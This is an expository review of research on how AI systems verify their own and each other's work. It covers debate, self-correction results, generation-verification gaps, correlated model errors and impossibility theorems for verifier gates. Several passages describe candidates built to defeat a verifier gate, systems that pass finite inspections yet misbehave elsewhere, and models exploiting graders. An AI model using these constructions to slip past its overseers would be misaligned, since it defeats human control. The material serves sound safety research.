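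Wentworth's example of a task without a certificate is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values. He couldn't check even a mathematical proof that one model is best, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. A debate would still help somewhat. If Alice recommends a refrigerator that is noisy at night, Bob can mention the noise, and the buyer may realise that it matters. This addresses Wentworth's complaint that he doesn't know what to look for, but it doesn't show that the refrigerator that wins the debate is the best one.

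In another of his examples, 100 workers each make one part of a product, and the product fails. If nobody has the necessary measurements, a worker can't find out whether his own part was good, even by arguing with an opponent.

In the reply to Wentworth, Christiano's side argued that delegation works even if some checks fail, as long as checking has a meaningful chance of catching cheating, and that people benefit from reviewing papers and code even though reviewers miss things. This argument is convincing when mistakes are tolerable and people can correct them later. It is much less convincing when one missed flaw would be disastrous, which is the case that worries Wentworth.

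Neither side offers a count of how often important tasks resemble the semiprime rather than the refrigerator. Coding has come to fit Wentworth's view better. *The Verification Horizon* argues that AI agents now write complex programs easily, and that reliably verifying those programs has become harder than writing them, because every test only approximates what the user wants.

### When the opponent is a copy

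Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with two copies of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any human. A novice can't judge a move that one copy recommends. But if the copies play the game out from there, the novice can count the score at the end. The copies are equally capable, but the second has the opposite goal, so it searches for replies that would expose a bad move.

Their only experiment with AI debaters also shows how opposed goals can help a weak judge. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Two players, both running the same search program, could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the players chose them. When the dishonest player didn't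 have to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

Neither player could lie about a pixel, and the experimenters told the honest player which digit was correct. Two copies of a real system aren't told the correct answer, so if both misread a 4 as a 9, neither has a reason to dispute the other's answer.

The theorems about doubly-efficient debate have the same gap. They guarantee that an honest player can beat any opponent, but they assume this player carries out the computation correctly. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake at step 40,000, Bob agrees with every false value that follows from it, and the judge never examines that step. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because it exposes contradictions between copies, and copies that share a false belief answer consistently.

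## 2023 to today: how well language models judge their own answers

A debate can't expose a mistake that both copies of a model share, so it matters how often a model can catch its own mistakes. In 2023 many researchers were optimistic about this. They had a language model answer a question, criticise its answer, and then answer again using the criticism. They called this *self-correction*. Some published gains were large, including one of about 15 percentage points on a test of common sense.

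### Why the first gains disappeared

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several of these gains to the answer key. The testing program had compared each answer with the known right one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model never had a chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, the model could also work through the options until the program stopped it. Huang and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of self-correction, with and without the key:

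| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every score fell. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it did change an answer, it turned right answers wrong more often than it turned wrong ones right.

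Some of the earlier comparisons had also been unfair, because self-correction uses more computation than a single answer. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's maths answers for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, they reached 83.0%. A majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%. (The copies had no opposed goals and no judge, so this wasn't a test of the debates that Irving and colleagues had proposed.)

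*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a short program can check perfectly. One kind of puzzle was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 such puzzles at the first attempt. When it criticised its own colourings and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, it solved 2. When the program did the checking, it solved about 38. The content of the criticism hardly mattered, since GPT-4 solved 40 when it was asked the same question up to 15 times, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

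GPT-4's verdicts on 500 proposed colourings explain the collapse. It accepted only 5 of the 118 valid colourings and 25 of the 382 invalid ones, so 17% of the colourings it accepted were valid, compared with 24% of those it rejected. But GPT-4 judged plans for stacking blocks much better, and self-criticism raised its score on that task from 40 to 55 out of 100.

These experiments are now dated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly checked their work only when prompted. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, often check and revise their reasoning unprompted. Some developers also train models specifically to find errors. The older results still help explain how a self-check can do harm.

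### How bad a check can be and still help

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, proved a simple condition for this. In their model a solution takes n steps. The generator proposes a step, which is right with probability μ, and the verifier either accepts it or sends it back for another try. One accepted wrong step ruins the final answer. Let e₋ be the share of right steps that the verifier rejects, and e₊ the share of wrong steps that it accepts. If the number of retries is unlimited, checking does no harm exactly when

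e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1.

Right steps then pass at least as often as wrong ones, so, by the formula for accepted answers, an accepted step is at least as likely to be right as an unchecked one. Even quite a poor verifier can therefore be useful. Suppose a solution has ten steps and μ is 0.9, so 35% of unchecked solutions are right. A verifier that rejects 30% of right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones raises this to 47%.

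GPT-4 rejected 95.8% of correct colourings and accepted 6.5% of incorrect ones. These error rates add up to slightly more than 100%, so the theorem correctly predicts that checking lowers the score. Its prediction is wrong for a disguised version of the block-stacking task. The error rates there were 97.1% and 0.5%, which add up to just under 100%, but checking still lowered GPT-4's score from 4 to 0 out of 100. The theorem assumes unlimited rounds, but GPT-4 had only 15, and a verifier that rejects 97% of correct plans needs far more than that to accept one.

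Yu and colleagues also trained tiny models, with at most 16 million parameters, on multiplication and sudoku. Learning to check steps made the models better at producing them. Reinforcement learning then raised scores on problems like those in training but did little to reduce verification errors.

### Measuring the generation-verification gap

The theorem takes the error rates as given. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model gains in practice from checking its own answers. A generator writes many answers to each question (128 in the experiments), a verifier scores them, and the experimenters discard those with low scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. If the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, this is essentially the verifier gain of Lu and colleagues. A *relative* gap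 divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 90% to 92% counts as 20%.

With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap, even on school maths problems that they sometimes solved. For larger models, the result depended on the method. When the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in the model's initial training.

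Complexity theory was a poor guide to which tasks models could improve on by checking their own answers. On small 4 × 4 sudokus, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their solutions, although a completed sudoku is easy to check and solving sudokus of arbitrary size is NP-hard. The 72-billion-parameter version improved from 8.8% to 25.8%. Small models apparently couldn't carry out even this short check reliably.

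Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately. The gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators made mistakes that were harder to detect. Combining several ways of checking increased the gap somewhat. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, keeping only answers that passed three different checks gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check.

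If the gap is positive, a model may be able to improve itself by training on the answers it has accepted. This worked, but the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for both small and large models.

### Sharpening: getting out what is already there

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve by training on its own answers, even though they give it no new information about the world. In this account, called *sharpening*, the model already gives good answers a high score, and training makes it produce those answers more often.

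In their simplest version, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so it can miss the answer with the highest score. Suppose the first word is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. A can continue in four equally likely ways, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 15%. B can continue in only one way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the most probable next word starts with A and produces a 15% answer. Sampling several complete answers and keeping the most probable one will usually find the 40% answer.

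A language model can easily compute the probability of a given answer, but finding its most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. This is a generation-verification gap within the model. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat building one answer by picking the most probable next word at each step. Choosing this way helps only when probable answers tend to be right, as they did for the small model Phi-3.5-Mini on competition maths.

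The model also has to produce the best answer sometimes. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand samples on average to produce it once. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes use fewer samples.

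Sharpening explains well why the self-improvement that Song and colleagues observed ended quickly. After a round or two, the model already produces the answers it rates highest, so little is left to filter. If its highest-rated answer to a question is wrong, training makes the right one rarer. Song and colleagues saw signs of this too, as single answers improved with each round but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell.

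### Choosing one answer out of eight

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap slightly differently. The verifier selects one answer from several, as a user who needs a single answer would, and the gap is the accuracy of the selected answers minus the accuracy of a single attempt.

In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (ICML 2026), Jain gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then selected one using its own judgement. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), and the selected solution was right on 36 (41.9%).

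Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the possible gain. If that means the distance from the accuracy s of a single attempt to 54.7%, then

(41.9 − s) / (54.7 − s) = 0.36,

which makes s about 34.7%. Picking one of the eight solutions at random would give the same accuracy on average. GPT-5.4-mini's judgement therefore added about 7 points out of a possible 20, and on 11 problems it passed over a right solution that it had already written. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain. Taking the most common answer was no remedy, because the eight attempts often gave many different answers.

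Jain also tried outside verifiers. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points, and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, those differences are three problems and two problems. If the stronger verifier and GPT-5.4-mini had differed on only those three, the outside verifier would be right on all three by chance one time in eight.

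The claim that the loss grows with capability is also weakly supported, since it rests on a comparison of two models from different companies. Jain calls the loss a structural ceiling on self-improvement, but the data don't establish that. The experiment measured how well two small, cheap models selected answers, and training can change that.

### What a correlated judge captures

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) uses a simple model to relate the quality of a judge to the gain from selecting among N candidates. In the model, each candidate has a true quality and a score from the judge. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation is ρ, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Picking the candidate with the highest score gives an expected gain in quality of exactly ρ times the gain from a perfect judge.

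The proof starts by measuring quality and score in standard deviations from their averages. Quality then equals ρ times the score, plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Choosing by score can't favour candidates with a good remainder, so the remainder averages zero. With eight candidates, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.71. To gain 1.42, it would need about 270 candidates.

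In this model, GPT-5.4-mini's 36% would correspond to a ρ of 0.36. But right and wrong answers don't follow a bell curve, and Reddy M and Karmakar found that the exact rule fails when its assumptions don't hold. In one experiment, a statistical model judged short programs by their surface features, with a ρ of about 0.50. From 4,096 candidates, it selected programs that scored only 32% as well as the best ones. With so many candidates, the judge always badly overrates some, and it selects those.

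AI judges of Python programs, by contrast, did better than their ρ of only about 0.12 suggested, reaching 74% of a perfect judge's score with 32 candidates. Their scores were too coarse for a straight-line correlation to capture, but still tended to put good programs near the top. The 74% also overstates their skill, because it compares total scores, and a random pick would earn part of that total. Using a rank correlation instead of ρ predicted the results much better, with a typical error of about 4 points.

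Judges with higher correlations did generally capture more of the gain. A weak judge also fell further short of a perfect one when there were more candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84% of the perfect judge's score when choosing between two programs and 73% when choosing among 32. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 86% to 82%, a decline small enough to be chance.

### Facts behave differently

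Song and colleagues expected self-checking to help little on factual questions, because nobody can work out a fact such as the capital of France by reasoning. Their results confirmed this. Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of such questions correctly, and filtering their answers using their own judgments added less than one percentage point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, nevertheless found a large gap between recognising facts and recalling them. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

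Results were similar for real facts. GPT-5.4 recalled the correct scores of basketball games played around 2013 50% of the time. When asked to confirm a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks GPT-5.4 to confirm their answer. If the two verdicts are independent, GPT-5.4 confirms only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10% and neither 18%.

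The two studies measure different things, because Song and colleagues had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues supplied both the right and the wrong ones. A model that never produces the right score can't select it, even if it would recognise it. A model may also be worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than ones an experimenter makes up. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues found that, on questions about weekly pop charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

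Models also have trouble verifying facts that change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked for the fact, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. The new training sentences never stated that the old answer had become false, and real news reports often don't either.

More reasoning left GPT-5.4's recall and its overall accuracy at verification about the same, but made it more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. On a hard proof, however, more reasoning can uncover a flaw.

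### Models trained to find their own mistakes

The strongest evidence for self-verification comes from models trained to do it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DeepSeek released in November 2025. The model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so no simple program can check them. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

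Mathematicians first scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores. However, the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that did not exist. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and a second model learned from these grades to judge whether a reported flaw was real. Feedback from the second model raised its average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate.

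The generator then had to write a proof and an assessment of it. About three-quarters of its reward depended on the verifier's score for the proof and the rest on the honesty and accuracy of the assessment, so it received a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. In the last two rounds, DeepSeek labelled these automatically. Because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, the verifier wrote many analyses of each proof, and further runs voted on whether the reported flaws were real. A proof received full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with the experts' judgments, but if every analysis missed a flaw, the flawed proof would have entered the training data labelled as correct.

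For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
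| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs the experts accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model had usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs, so it often detected its own failures, which GPT-4 in 2023 did not.

The model produced these proofs without an outside judge, but it had learned from human scores how to judge proofs. DeepSeek's results therefore show that a model can learn an outside standard and apply it to new problems. They don't show how well the model would have done without such a standard.

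Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to produce better answers left it weak at verifying them, even on the same task. Training it to verify its answers, however, also made it better at producing them.

### Different models, same mistakes

Having a different model check the answers works less well if the models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often they do in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, their wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did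 more accurate models, even those from different companies.

When models make the same mistakes, voting can do worse than relying on one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example with 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

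Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On one, every model chose the same option, and on six more, all but one did. The models agreed on these seven because the test was flawed. Figures like 60% may therefore overstate how often models share a real mistake, especially for the most accurate models, which make few real mistakes.

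Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from another model family helped more than self-verification or a verifier from the same family, and that the benefit shrank as generator and verifier became more alike. After training for reasoning, models gained less from checking themselves but more from checking across families.

Judges may also favour their own work. *UDA* (2025) compared the ratings that models gave their own answers with those from other judges. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% across models, so some models underrate themselves. Models that favour their own answers may do so because they recognise their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

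A model may rate its own answer highly because it is biased or because the answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers separate the two by using tasks with checkable answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) did this for hard mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. Both models were worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its own errors because they were harder to see, rather than because it favoured its own work.

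## 2025 and 2026: impossibility theorems for AI systems that judge themselves

A theorem can cover AI systems that nobody has built yet, whereas measurements of how well particular models check their own answers may not hold for the next generation. From 2025 onwards, researchers published many theorems about AI systems that judge themselves or each other, because such judgements had become routine. For example, a coding agent may propose a change to its own code, prompt or training, and an automated reviewer then decides whether to install it. Many of the new proofs are short adaptations of Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's. What is new is mostly the definitions, and the conclusions depend heavily on them.

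### A trusted system that never errs

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider systems that may answer "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A randomised system only needs some chance of solving each one.

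Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system has all three. The simplest version of their proof concerns a deterministic system A that always finishes and has to determine whether a given program always stops. They write a program G that runs A on G's own text. G loops forever if A answers "always stops", and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

An accurate A can't answer "always stops", because G would then loop forever and the answer would be wrong. G therefore always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can work this out in a few lines, but A can never give the right answer.

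The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. For these systems, G receives a record of a possible run of A and checks that each step is valid. If A had any chance of answering "always stops", a record of a run with that answer would exist, and G could use it to produce a contradiction.

Another version of the theorem has a time limit, so it doesn't depend on programs that run forever. A program runs A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps, and it stops only if A outputs "no". The correct output is "no", but an accurate A can't produce it until it has run for almost T steps. If T is 10³⁰ and A carries out a billion steps per second, that takes about 30 trillion years. The human proof that the program won't stop within T steps is equally short for every T.

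The problem remains in a version that allows some error, in which A may answer "halts" with some probability p, as long as the program's true chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of p. If A always finishes, there is still a program that halts with at least 99% probability but on which A always abstains.

### The same argument against people

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do things no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim this, and they mention a standard objection to it, that people can't be certain of their own soundness either. But their theorem still seems to imply that humans have an advantage over machines.

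The same construction works on a person. Suppose a program displays its own text and gives Alice an hour to press a button that means "yes, this program will stop". If she presses it, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops when the hour is up. If Alice never errs, she won't press the button, so the program will stop. Bob can conclude this if he trusts Alice, and so can a machine programmed to assume that she never errs. Alice can work it out too, but pressing the button would make her answer false. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a similar example, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert.

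The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from an observer who trusts it, and that observer can be another AI model. A model that gives different answers from A could solve G by assuming that A is accurate, but an exact copy of a deterministic A could not, because it would give the same answer as A.

Trust matters less to the theorem than the title suggests. An accurate A fails on G whether or not anybody trusts it. An observer who trusts A gains only the premise that A is accurate, and the observer's conclusion is no more certain than that premise. A might also be able to prove "if A is accurate, then G always stops", just as a theory T can prove that Gödel's sentence follows from Con(T). Developers could add the premise to A, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that there would then be a new program that the improved system couldn't solve. Turing's progression of theories has the same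 limitation at every stage.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also so strict that a system that solved every problem except G would not meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

### A candidate that is good if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that replace themselves with new versions. A *gate* is a verifier that receives the current program p and a candidate replacement q, and always either accepts or rejects q. The candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p. In the main example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops.

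A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate is both. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. For any gate V, they build a candidate q that does the following:

1. It runs V on p and q's own text.
2. If V accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If V rejects q, it outputs 1.

If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can use its own text in this way.

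V rejects q even though q is a real improvement. The candidate q runs V's code and doesn't look up what the developers decided, so it would still output 1 if an engineer overruled V and installed q. A different gate could accept q, but that gate would fail on a candidate built from its own code.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, much as a model in training may learn to exploit whatever grades it. They also extend the result to an easier task, in which a search procedure only has to return one improvement from a list if there is any. Their list consists of copies of p and one candidate that outputs 0 if the procedure selects it and 1 if not.

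Making the gate random doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always finishes, and errs with probability at most one third on every input. A deterministic program could try every sequence of coin tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be both sound and complete, but no program can decide this question. Interactive proofs differ because their random questions let a weak verifier check claims that a slower program could decide anyway.

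Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to build, but q still exists, and every decision to accept or reject reveals something about the gate. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a program. Moser and colleagues see human oversight as one of the options their theorems leave open. But a candidate that could predict a human reviewer's decision could defeat her in the same way the program with the button defeats Alice.

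### What time limits restore and what they hide

Guarantees become possible again when the gate works within fixed limits. Suppose the score counts only outputs that appear within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates, each of which the generator must produce within a fixed time. The gate can then run each candidate for up to T steps and return the first one that scores higher than p. It returns only candidates that raise this limited score, and it always finds one if any of the candidates do.

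The gate's search takes more than T steps, so the self-referring candidate, which runs the gate, can't finish in time and now scores 0. This solution gives the verifier more computing time than any candidate gets, so it doesn't cover the case where the two are equally capable.

The limited score can also rise while the system gets worse. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs, shown here for ten tasks. The original program solves all ten, but each takes slightly too long to count. Every update makes one task fast and breaks another:

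| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates because the number of tasks solved in time rises from 0 to 5, even though the number solved at all falls from 10 to 5. None of these programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast the losses could grow if the generator adapted to the testing schedule.

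### Calibration without an answer key

Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that nobody can estimate a model's *calibration error* from the model's own signals without *labels*, meaning known right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

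The proof compares two worlds in which the model behaves identically. One of Wang's worlds requires an accuracy above 100%, but the argument is easy to repair. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. In one world 90% of its answers are right, so its calibration error is 0, and in the other none are right, so the error is 90 percentage points. The questions and the model's answers, confidence and internal workings are the same in both worlds, so any estimate based only on these is also the same, and it must be wrong by at least 45 points in one of them. More data of the same kind or a cleverer judge cannot reduce this minimum error. For a model that is always 100% confident, the minimum is 50 points, which is the bound Wang states.

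This is convincing for questions such as the score of a basketball game, where the answer depends on events the judge can't observe. But Wang goes too far by applying the theorem to every judge that sees only questions and answers, however capable. The product of two given numbers is the same in every possible world, so a judge can label a claimed factorization of RSA-896 as correct or incorrect by multiplying the factors itself.

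Contradictions can also reveal calibration error without labels. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer, and two answers sampled in the same way disagree on 40% of the questions. At most one of two different answers is right, so the model's average accuracy is at most 50% on those questions and at most 80% overall. It is therefore overconfident by at least 15 points. Agreement proves much less, because the model may make the same mistake both times.

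Wang's experiments add little support. They test whether a model's confidence predicts the size of its calibration gap, and mostly find no statistically significant relationship. But some of the tests compare only a few groups of answers. One found a rank correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three groups would give.

Labels solve the problem, but good models need more of them. Let ε be the model's error rate and m the number of labelled questions. Wang proves that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the best possible estimate of the calibration error is off by about

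(Lε/m)^(1/3)

in the worst case, where L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. To keep this inaccuracy at a fixed fraction of ε, m has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error rate quadruples the number of labels needed. If the auditor can choose which levels of confidence to test, the inaccuracy falls to about (ε/m)^(1/2), and halving the error rate only doubles the number of labels.

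Wang calculates that for a model with a 16% error rate on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, calibration differences below about 2.8 points are undetectable. The corresponding figure for accuracy is 0.6 points.

### Many updates with almost no risk

A gate that reviews a long series of updates has to be very strict about each one. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how much this strictness reduces the share of safe updates accepted by a classifier, which uses some features of an update to predict whether it is safe. If safe and unsafe updates can look alike, a classifier that accepts fewer unsafe updates must also accept fewer safe ones.

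In Scrivens's main example, the features of safe and unsafe updates follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If a classifier can accept only one in a million unsafe updates on average, the best one accepts only about 87 in a million safe updates. Scrivens compares this with a sound verifier that accepts about 500,000 in a million safe updates and no unsafe ones.

That verifier starts from a system known to be safe by a certain margin, and from a limit on how much a change of a given size can affect the system's behaviour. It accepts every change small enough that its effect must stay within the margin. Both the verifier and the classifier are rules for accepting or rejecting updates, but the verifier does better because it has information that separates a region of safe updates from the unsafe ones. Every system it accepts stays close to the original, so 500,000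 accepted updates don't add up to 500,000 steps of progress unless somebody verifies new starting points along the way.

Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A change counted as safe if it didn't make the model much worse at predicting text. All 50 changes tested inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The limit on the effect of a change was an estimate with a safety factor, so the verifier wasn't provably sound in this test.

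### Finding answers faster without finding more of them

A system can also improve without extending the range of problems it can solve. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that repairs small logical formulas. Each formula has eight inputs and seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible formulas. The agent has to find the one that computes a required function, and an exact checker compares its candidates with that function on all 256 input combinations.

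When the agent tried candidates in order, it needed 1,094 calls to the checker on average. In another version, the checker returned an input that the candidate got wrong, and the agent skipped every later candidate that also got that input wrong. This reduced the average to 10.42 calls, but that count excludes the extra work the agent had to do. Both versions found all 2,187 functions.

If the agent could change only the four operators next to the inputs, it could reach 81 functions. No search strategy could find the others, because the rules rejected every formula that computed them. Lu's main theorem generalizes this observation: an updated system can solve a previously unreachable problem only if it can use evidence that the old rules excluded, or if its verifier accepts something that the old one rejected.

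Lu used an exact checker and no neural network, so the numbers don't predict how much feedback helps a language model. They do show that a higher benchmark score can come entirely from faster search. Similarly, taking the majority verdict of repeated independent checks can make the verdict more reliable, but it doesn't widen the range of problems the system can solve.

### Soundness, completeness and speed

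Two papers state a trilemma for verifying that an AI system meets a specification. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no procedure can at once be sound, cover every possible input and run in polynomial time, though it can have any two of these properties. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a version that replaces full coverage with completeness.

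A fast verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Exhaustive search is both sound and complete for a single fixed, finite system, but it can be impractically slow. Gumbau Mezquita notes that verifying such a system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and PSPACE differ. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary specification holds in every finite environment.

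Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It uses Rice's theorem to show that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next modification will preserve safety. Particular systems can still have a lasting certificate. For example, a pump controller might rewrite its planning code every night but send every command through a fixed limiter that it can't alter. Its behaviour keeps changing, but engineers can prove once that the pumps will never exceed their limit.

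Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that inspect a finite number of inputs at each stage and accept any system that behaves correctly on them. For every such verifier, there is a system that passes every inspection and misbehaves on all other inputs. The system's design must depend on which inputs the verifier will inspect. If the verifier instead picks 1,000 inputs at random after the design is fixed, a system that misbehaves on 1% of inputs has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. But a system that misbehaves on one input in a million would still pass about 99.9% of the time.

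### The price of abstaining

Most of these theorems allow a sound verifier that sometimes abstains, so what matters in practice is how often it must abstain. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It proves that no fixed sound verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases exceed a certain complexity. The theorem doesn't show how common the missed cases are, and a proof supplied with an individual case may still show that it complies.

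Abstaining can lead to many unnecessary rejections when a system has to learn how to verify. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner given a finite list of verifiers, one of which is right. Suppose the list has 1,024. If the learner is allowed both to accept wrong steps and to reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it can accept a step only when all the remaining verifiers do. Each unnecessary rejection may then eliminate just one verifier, so in the worst case the learner rejects 1,023 correct steps.

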